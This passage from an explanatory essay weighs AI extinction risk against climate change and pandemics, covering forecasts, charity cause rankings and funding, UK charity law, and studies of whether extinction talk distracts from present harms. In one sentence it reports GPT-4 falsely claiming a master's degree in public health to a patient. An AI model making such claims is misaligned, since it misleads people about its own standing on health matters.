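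The participants finished these forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Several systems did so that year. This is a good reason to distrust their low estimates of the risk from AI, though forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about extinction. Some newer estimates are much higher. Paul Christiano's rough figure of 10% for an AI takeover within a year is as high as Ord's estimate for a century.

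Ranking by probability also depends on who chooses to become an expert. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to study the subject, while people who think the idea is silly usually work on something else. This is also true to some degree of nuclear war and pandemics, but those fields attract people for other reasons too, such as an interest in diplomacy or medicine.

### "Neither"

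Some climate campaigners object to the ranking itself. In *The messy landscape of artificial intelligence ethics and risk*, Gail Bradbrook (2024), who co-founded the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion, advises activists on how to respond when AI campaigners ask them to join protests. She asks what people mean when they describe the risks of AI as "worse than climate change". She suspects that they are responding, perhaps subconsciously, less to how many people would die than to which people, because AI might threaten even the rich in Europe and North America.

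This explains why some people pay more attention to AI, but it is not a fair account of the argument, since a danger that kills everyone also kills everyone in poor countries. Bradbrook cites the climate scientist Johan Rockström as suggesting that warming could kill half of humanity, about four billion people. A forecaster could accept that figure and still consider AI more likely to cause extinction. Her criticism works better against people who talk as though only extinction matters. By that standard, four billion deaths, probably mostly among the poor, would not count.

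She answers "Neither" when asked which issue is more important. She thinks both come from a system of domination and endless growth that is about 5,000 years old, and that activists should confront this cause directly. Competition for profit helps explain why companies burn oil and race to build AI, but her explanation is too broad to guide policy. If Christiano is even roughly right about the timing, there is no time to wait for that system to end.

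Bradbrook also suspects that billionaires use fear of AI to win favourable rules, but she calls a pause in developing artificial general intelligence "of course sensible" as a precaution. Elsewhere in the note, she advises technologists working for the liberation of people in the global south not to hold back on development, because "bad actors" will not hold back. AI companies give much the same reason for refusing to pause.

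Her strongest point is that the dangers are connected. She complains that people barely mention the resources AI consumes. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, just under 3% of the world's total, and some of it will come from coal and gas. AI may also help with climate change, for instance by warning farmers of drought. Droughts and floods could make wars more likely, including between countries with nuclear weapons.

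The closest connection is between AI and pandemics. The UN panel warns that AI may allow novices to misuse biotechnology. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a virus, Ord would count the deaths under engineered pandemics, while a signatory of the 2023 statement could count them under AI. Rankings that treat the dangers as separate can therefore make one look smaller by counting part of it under another. The label often makes no practical difference, because a system that detects new viruses early would protect people whether a human or an AI had designed the viruses.

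## How do grant-making charities rank AI against climate change and pandemics?

Grant-making charities have to compare AI with other dangers to decide where their money goes. Many funders of work on AI risk use a method from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The best-known ranking made this way puts AI first, engineered pandemics close behind and climate change well below both, though donors don't always follow it.

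### Good done per extra dollar

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their careers, compares problems by asking how much one more dollar or one more worker would achieve. The worst problem therefore does not automatically come first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the question into three factors:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
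- Solvability, or tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources.
- Neglectedness is how few resources people already devote to it.

Multiplied together, the three give the good done per extra dollar:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

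The percentages cancel, leaving the quantity a donor wants to know. Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose which of two diseases to spend it on (the numbers are invented).

| | Larger problem | Smaller problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending a year | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Deaths that doubled spending would prevent | 10% | 5% |
| $1 million as a share of current spending | 0.01% | 10% |
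| Deaths that the extra $1 million would prevent | 0.001%, or 10 people | 0.5%, or 500 people |

The smaller disease kills a tenth as many people and is half as solvable, but the donation saves 50 times as many lives there because existing spending on it is a thousand times lower. That advantage would disappear with enough new funding. If each doubling of spending still saved 5,000 lives, the donation would save as many lives against either disease once spending on the smaller one reached $500 million.

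80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem beats another only if the gap is at least four points, meaning that work on the higher-scoring problem looks at least 100 times as effective. They treat a gap of three points or fewer as a close call.

How broadly a charity defines a problem also affects the score. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health to work on. Loss of control over AI is a fairly narrow problem and climate change is a very broad one, so a comparison between them may favour AI for the same reason.

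### Why climate change comes ninth

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016. That year it scored AI as over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, though 80,000 Hours doubts that the largest gaps in its scores are real.

The 80,000 Hours list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January ranks power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. Conflict between great powers is fifth, global health eighth and climate change ninth and last. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) moved nuclear weapons from a separate entry into great power conflict. Even so, the organisation considers every problem on the list, including climate change, far more pressing than what most people work on.

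80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* argues that climate change is unlikely to end civilisation. Warming of 2–3°C is most likely, and most of the Earth would stay habitable even at 6°C. If the economy keeps growing by 2.5% a year, people will be about six times richer in 75 years, and still 4.2 times richer after a 30% loss from warming. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, could kill more than 90% of the population.

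The income calculation is a bad guide to suffering, because average income can be high while the poorest people, whom warming will hurt most, still go hungry. It also depends on growth continuing at its usual pace on a much hotter planet. But neither weakness means that climate change is likely to cause extinction, which matters most in this ranking.

The other argument is about money, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which spending is counted. The same guide puts philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for pandemic prevention, or between six and ten to one. Total spending is $1.6 trillion against less than $10 billion, or more than 160 to one. The organisation's main list puts the ratio at 500 to one. Using 500 to one instead of six to one would add almost four points to the case for pandemics, nearly enough to turn a tie into a confident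 ranking. The lower ratios are probably fairer, because climate finance includes solar farms whose owners expect a profit, and 80,000 Hours recommends counting only effort aimed directly at a problem.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, which already ranked AI first, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Its staff thought AGI could arrive within a decade and that people had limited time to influence it before laws and norms settled. They admitted that they were "taking a bet" and that other causes would become more neglected. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but they now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before.

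80,000 Hours ranks AI first and climate change ninth. It no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI and warns that its views on them may go out of date, so its ranking of climate change is based on old research.

### Where the money goes

80,000 Hours gives advice, while Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, directs donors' money. Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* uses the same three factors and illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but gets about 100 times as much research money.

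Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to a problem's importance, and will fund a crowded cause if it is important enough. It also divides its money among several moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the top-ranked cause. It announced its largest grant ever, $276 million with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is nevertheless growing fast. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Biosecurity grants, which aim to prevent or contain pandemics and biological attacks, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, AI received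 more than five times as much as biosecurity.

The order is different at Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to good causes. The charity's *Reducing climate damage* reports that its Climate Fund granted $38.8 million in 2025. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), also from Founders Pledge, describes grants of just over $1 million for risks from the most advanced AI. Much of the difference comes from donors. The charity's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) reports that one anonymous supporter gave the Climate Fund $60 million in 2026.

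Founders Pledge also looks for neglected work within climate change. China produces nearly a third of the world's emissions but receives less than 6% of climate philanthropy, so Founders Pledge funds research there on converting coal plants to nuclear power. It also supports conservative climate groups that other donors overlook. A donor who rules out climate change because the cause as a whole is well funded would miss these underfunded projects.

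The Future of Life Institute publishes no ranking of AI against climate change and pandemics, but the projects on its *Our work* page are mostly about AI. One of them is a letter, written with the group of former leaders called The Elders, that asked governments to act on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The letter does not reflect how unevenly the institute divides its own effort. The institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants.

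ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to reduce climate change. That was about 2.1% of all giving worldwide.

| Cause | Whose money | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | More than $1 billion |
| Mostly AI | Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million |
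| Advanced AI | Founders Pledge | First half of 2026 | Just over $1 million |
| Biosecurity | Coefficient Giving | 2026, so far | More than $150 million |
| Pandemic prevention | All philanthropy, estimated by 80,000 Hours | A year | About $1 billion |
| Climate change | Founders Pledge | 2025 | $38.8 million |
| Climate change | All philanthropy, estimated by ClimateWorks | 2024 | $11.7–18.4 billion |

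Climate change still attracts far more philanthropy than AI safety. But Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about as much to AI in 2026 as all philanthropists give each year to prevent pandemics.

### From grants to headlines

Some of this money pays for public argument. In January 2026 the University of Toronto announced a gift of US$700,000 from Good Ventures to support Geoffrey Hinton's work as an advocate for AI safety. The gift lets him choose the events where he can do most good, according to University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Hinton wants people to know about the risks so that they will put "counter pressure" on politicians. (The Hinton Lectures are a separate project with other sponsors.)

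Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls and press work. The think tank wants to protect Britain's AI Security Institute from political neglect. Its newsroom has already placed coverage in *The Times*, the *Guardian* and other outlets. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025 and has started a national advertising campaign in the United States. Its *2025 Grants* lists support for film and television, a faith group in Utah, a "pro-family" AI project and a journalism project whose reporting the institute says it does not control.

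Funders can also influence the debate by supporting the groups whose evidence people cite. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test that the UN's scientific panel used to show AI's progress. They recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A person who hears Hinton speak, reads about the attack and looks up a graph of AI progress may be getting information from three beneficiaries of closely connected funders, though neither grant is a reason to reject the findings.

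### Do the numbers mean anything?

A donor who applies the formula to malaria nets can start from trials that counted deaths, but for AI the donor has to guess both how likely a catastrophe is and what share of the risk more research would remove. Toby Ord puts the likelihood at 1 in 10, while the forecasting tournament's figure, for a slightly different outcome, is 0.38%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, AI's scale shrinks about 26-fold and its score falls by nearly three points. The guess about research may be even less reliable, because nobody can observe whether a grant prevented an extinction.

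80,000 Hours replies that refusing to compare problems means choosing among them without much thought. It also says that if it dropped its concern for future generations and animals, AI and pandemics could still rank first because they threaten people alive today, provided that powerful AI is close. If it also gave up its beliefs about AI and its focus on catastrophic risks, global health might rank first. Climate change does not rank first in any of the alternatives 80,000 Hours describes.

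This is a good answer to people who refuse to compare causes at all, but it doesn't justify a precise ranking. With uncertainty this large, it seems better to spread money across different outlooks, as Coefficient Giving does, and to follow the rule that a three-point gap is a close call.

### A small circle of donors

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including just over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, therefore supplied most of the money. The Future of Life Institute received 99% of its revenue that year from one donor. That donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, which appears in the institute's accounts with $45.2 million. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board.

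When a few donors believe that AI could kill everyone, researchers who agree can find jobs more easily than researchers who don't. After some years most specialists may share the donors' view, and the donors can then cite the specialists. The organisations that rank causes also have ties to each other. 80,000 Hours uses the framework that Coefficient Giving created and still draws on Coefficient Giving's advice. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also recommended grants of $1.5 million and about $1 million to Founders Pledge. If all three agree that AI deserves attention, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

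Money does not explain every belief, though. Hinton left Google and began warning the public in 2023, well before the gift to his university. Philanthropists may also be a better source of funding for researchers than the companies whose products they are testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that the institute takes no money from Big Tech and that a large, unconditional gift in 2021 from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin has helped protect its independence.

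That protection may become harder to maintain across the field. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge in philanthropy. If many of the new donors own shares in AI companies, people who profit from the technology will be funding research into whether it is safe.

### When a neglected cause fills up

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If funding for the whole field grew that fast, AI's neglectedness score would fall by about one and a half points. 80,000 Hours accepts that its list would have to change completely if everyone followed its advice, but thinks this is unlikely. It counts fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce AI risks worldwide, including about 1,000 working on alignment and control.

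Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to run them. That is a strong argument for training researchers but a weaker one for more money. The funder encourages organisations to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and a dollar that raises the pay of someone already doing the work achieves less than one that brings in somebody new. But the danger may have grown since 2024, which would raise AI's scale even as its neglectedness falls.

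A funder that puts importance ahead of neglectedness can also keep funding a cause that its own grants have made crowded. Coefficient Giving says it reviews its funds periodically and sometimes closes one. While its AI programme is still expanding so quickly, it is hard to tell whether it would ever shrink the programme because other donors had arrived.

### What the law allows

Charities that fund advocacy take sides on a contested question, and the law limits how they may do so. In England and Wales, the regulator, the Charity Commission, sets out its rules in *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022). An organisation can be a charity only if all its purposes are charitable and benefit the public. It cannot have a political purpose, but it can campaign to achieve its charitable ones.

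The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* defines political activity to include attempts to change the decisions of foreign governments and international organisations. Lobbying the United Nations for a treaty on superintelligence would therefore count, though a charity could do it lawfully if the treaty would advance its purposes. Mills & Reeve's *Charities and political campaigning* explains that a wildlife charity may call for laws to protect nature, but campaigning cannot be the only reason a charity exists. A body set up solely to get advanced AI banned would probably not qualify as a charity.

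An educational charity may teach people about a dispute, but it may not exist to win it. In 2000 the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to the Project on Demilitarisation, which wanted to educate the public about disarmament. The judges objected that the project took for granted that disarmament was the way to achieve peace, which was a political question, though they had no objection to teaching that peace is better than war. A charity could likewise teach that human survival is worth protecting and explain the arguments about AI, but its claim to charitable status would be weaker if its purpose assumed that a halt to AI development was the answer. Conway Hall's society, whose purposes are educational, can safely invite a speaker who wants a halt.

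Trustees, the people legally in charge of a charity, are responsible for its campaigns even when staff run them. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities (CC9)*, they must not let anyone use the charity to promote personal or party political views. A trustee who fears AI needs a reason connected with the charity's purposes before spending its money on a campaign.

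The Charity Commission repeated its advice in *Charities and campaigning* (2026), before that May's elections to the Welsh parliament and local councils. A charity could ask candidates from every party to support tests of advanced AI, but it could not tell voters which party to vote for.

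## Does talk of AI extinction draw attention away from other problems?

Charities pay for campaigns to get more people to think about AI extinction, and critics who call the subject a distraction can mean any of three things. They may mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. They may mean that lawmakers, funders and journalists give extinction the time and money they would otherwise have given to those harms. Or they may mean that fear of AI replaces concern about climate change or pandemics.

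Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a legislator might drop a bill on hiring software to work on superintelligence even though voters cared about hiring as much as ever. So far, experiments have found little sign that extinction stories make the public worry less about present harms. The evidence on lawmakers and funders is patchier, and the evidence on whether extinction talk draws attention away from climate change comes mostly from other crises.

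### The critics' case

The complaint that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from other problems is older than the open letters of 2023. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

The best-known version of this argument came on 31 March 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had warned about the dangers of large language models in a 2021 paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed worker exploitation and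 data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

That complaint goes slightly too far, because Gebru and colleagues also praised the letter's proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media. Their better argument is that if people think of a program as a "powerful digital mind", they may blame the program, rather than the company that built it, for what it does. This would be a problem even if people had unlimited attention. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their products produce.

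*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the idea also lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

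*Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, accuses the journal of failing to consider what would happen if it were wrong. If the danger is real and governments ignore it, everyone may die. That is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but it can't settle how much attention extinction deserves, since anyone can invent an unlikely disaster with enormous stakes. The reply also doesn't answer *Nature*'s point about a race. If alarm does encourage countries to race, people who fear extinction have the most reason to worry about it.

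### The falling sky

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five bioethicists in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, makes a longer case. It begins with a Buddhist tale in which a falling fruit convinces a hare that the world is ending. The hare's panic starts a stampede, and a lion stops the animals just before they run into the sea.

Jecker and colleagues are particularly concerned about technology leaders who head public debates on ethics. These leaders have a conflict of interest because a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias their judgement about something that ought to matter more. The conflict need not be financial or even conscious. The most powerful AI companies are in rich Western countries, and their staff may assume that everyone shares the concerns common there. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, in which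 the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country was represented.

This is a good reason to invite other speakers but a weaker explanation of why executives talk about extinction, because people who profit from AI also have an obvious motive to play down the danger, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did in September 2026. Companies can use the distraction argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges.

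The harms that Jecker and colleagues want people to notice are real. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. GPT-4 claimed to have a master's degree in public health when a patient asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug. About 90% of people in Mozambique lack internet access, so the average household there produces no digital data, and developers who train AI on such data may overlook that household's needs.

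Jecker and colleagues also think it inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume these dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential. Many forecasters disagree, including both groups in the 2022 tournament, who thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Governments could remove the inconsistency by doing more about the other dangers. Jecker and colleagues would probably welcome that, since they want to use a "wide-angle lens" and take existential risk seriously alongside everything else.

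Their article doesn't measure anyone's attention. The closest thing to such a measurement is a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 69% worried that AI tools would make researchers rely on patterns they don't understand, and 58% that the tools would entrench bias. The poll was about the use of AI in science, so extinction was unlikely to dominate the answers. If anything, it is slight evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because many of the scientists still worried about present problems in a year full of extinction headlines.

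*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps that critics tend to combine. A critic who argues that extinction talk distracts from present harms by bringing investment into AI has to show that investment rose, that extinction talk caused the rise, and that the extra investment made people neglect present harms. Investment did rise in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both excited investors and frightened other people. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

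### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. The two political scientists preregistered the experiments, publishing their predictions and methods in advance so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results.

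Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic risk, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three main measures:

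- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that answers to it might reflect both how likely a problem is and how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. The third used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each scale. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of predictions they tested.

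| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
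| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising ratings by 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, and the rise in the first experiment remained statistically significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

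The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Its p-value after correction was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so it would be wrong to dismiss it. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. Based on the p-value of that result, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points among those participants is unlikely. But the third experiment included only Americans, while half the people in the second were British, so it would have missed the effect if extinction headlines distract British readers but not American ones.

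*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calls the overall result unsurprising, because learning about one danger of something seldom makes its other dangers less frightening. The post also questions Hoes and Gilardi's other main finding, that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely, and AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People can worry more about the less likely of two harms, as a parent may worry more about a kidnapping than a scraped knee.

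### What five headlines can't show

The participants read five headlines in one sitting. A newspaper reader in September 2026 might have seen that many about AI extinction in a morning, and as many again the next day. Such repetition could make people stop caring about AI at all, or it could increase every kind of concern. The control group had also already been exposed to the subject, since the experiments began about eight months after the 2023 extinction statement. If the extinction talk of 2023 had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

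People could also rate every danger highly, because their rating of one did not limit their rating of another. Governments and voters often have to choose. A fairer test of distraction might ask people to divide a fixed budget between bias audits and research on controlling superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes and to support a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a choice, but the results in their main text are all separate ratings.

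The experiments also did not measure what ministers, editors or foundations do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the study is evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions, funding and regulation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

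The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, went further. According to the LessWrong post, he welcomed the study as a chance to admit that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between individuals' opinions and the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared distraction had not occurred in either. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

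### Lawmakers

Talk of AI extinction has reached lawmakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, give several examples. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio later chaired one of the groups that drafted the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, created an oversight board and made companies legally liable.

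These examples show that the warning influenced policy. Critics who call it a distraction also need to show that lawmakers neglected something else as a result, and there is much less evidence of that. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright and regulates software that screens job applicants. The code of practice has chapters on transparency and copyright as well as one on safety. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed several bills against deepfakes the same month.

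Bareis and colleagues also cite the ties between Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and between the vice-president, JD Vance, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. They think these alliances have moved existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to believe, because Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and Trump later called the danger a hoax.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a better test because it came five months after the extinction statement, when interest in the subject was high. It required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers would draw away money and legislators' attention, but she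 welcomed the order as comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its measures against bias and its safety tests. General opposition to regulation did more damage to both causes than either had done to the other. The LessWrong post suggests that AI ethics drew attention away from extinction risk, because Trump's officials came to associate the word "safety" with AI ethics and stopped listening to warnings about extinction. But the post has no more measurements to support this than most critics had for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from other problems.

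The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 gives the critics stronger support. Three of its four round tables on risks were on subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British government explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms, which was reasonable for a single meeting. Still, distraction is most plausible in settings like a summit, where the number of sessions is limited and a session on one subject can't be used for another.

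Some politicians agreed with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article objects that the way people in rich countries debate present and future harms fits poorer countries badly. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before today's chatbots existed.

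None of this shows what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Biden might have issued a stronger order on bias, or no order at all because AI seemed less urgent.

### Funders and journalists

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The grants also paid to train people who went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government. If a think tank fills its three AI posts with people who studied loss of control, it may have nobody who knows about biased hiring software. Such hiring is probably the most plausible way for extinction talk to crowd out other work, though the effect would be hard to measure.

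Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would pay for malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". The temptation to move money away from such causes is real, but donors haven't fully given in to it, since Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever is for malaria nets.

Some groups that work on AI's present harms also received more money after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for the research institute that Gebru founded. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current effects on the public.

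Grants can take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may date from before the surge in extinction talk. A cause can also receive more money each year while its share of the total shrinks. If spending on AI safety grows sixfold and spending on present harms only doubles, people working on present harms will have more money, but officials may still ask them for advice less often.

A newspaper's front page has limited space, so a story about extinction must displace another, though that may be a story about football rather than biased software. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, so extinction stories don't seem to have crowded out interest in AI's present harms. But ChatGPT was making people curious about every aspect of AI at the time, and interest in those harms might have risen faster without the extinction stories.

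Extinction talk may also have had less influence than its supporters and critics assumed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concluded, before the alarm of 2026, that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public action.

### A finite pool of worry

Some critics thought that talk of AI extinction would distract people from unrelated dangers. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argued that making extinction a global priority would probably draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, pointed out that the extinction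 statement left out climate change even though catastrophic warming had "very likely already begun". According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection among Americans who rejected the statement was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more.

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can cope with only so many bad things at once, so when they become more worried about one danger, they become less worried about others. Climate Institute's *There’s been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits the term to the psychologist Elke Weber, who introduced it in 2006.

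In an early study, farmers in Argentina said how worried they were about politics, the economy and the weather, and were then shown a climate forecast (Grist, 2010). The farmers who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics. Grist also reports that when unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person could choose only one issue. If more people chose jobs, fewer could choose anything else, even if everyone was as worried about the environment as before.

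### What COVID-19 did to concern about climate change

The pandemic was a much better test because a frightening new danger arrived suddenly and affected almost everyone. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019, and a second survey of 1,858 of the same people in June 2020, about three months into lockdown.

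If worry is finite, people should have rated climate change as less serious the second time they were asked. On three of four measures of seriousness, their ratings did not change significantly. On the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", ratings fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People were slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

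The topics people discussed did change. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it began.

Survey respondents said how serious they thought climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much they worried about it. Other events, including school strikes and the Australian wildfires, may also have kept concern up, although hearing about these made no measurable difference to the answers.

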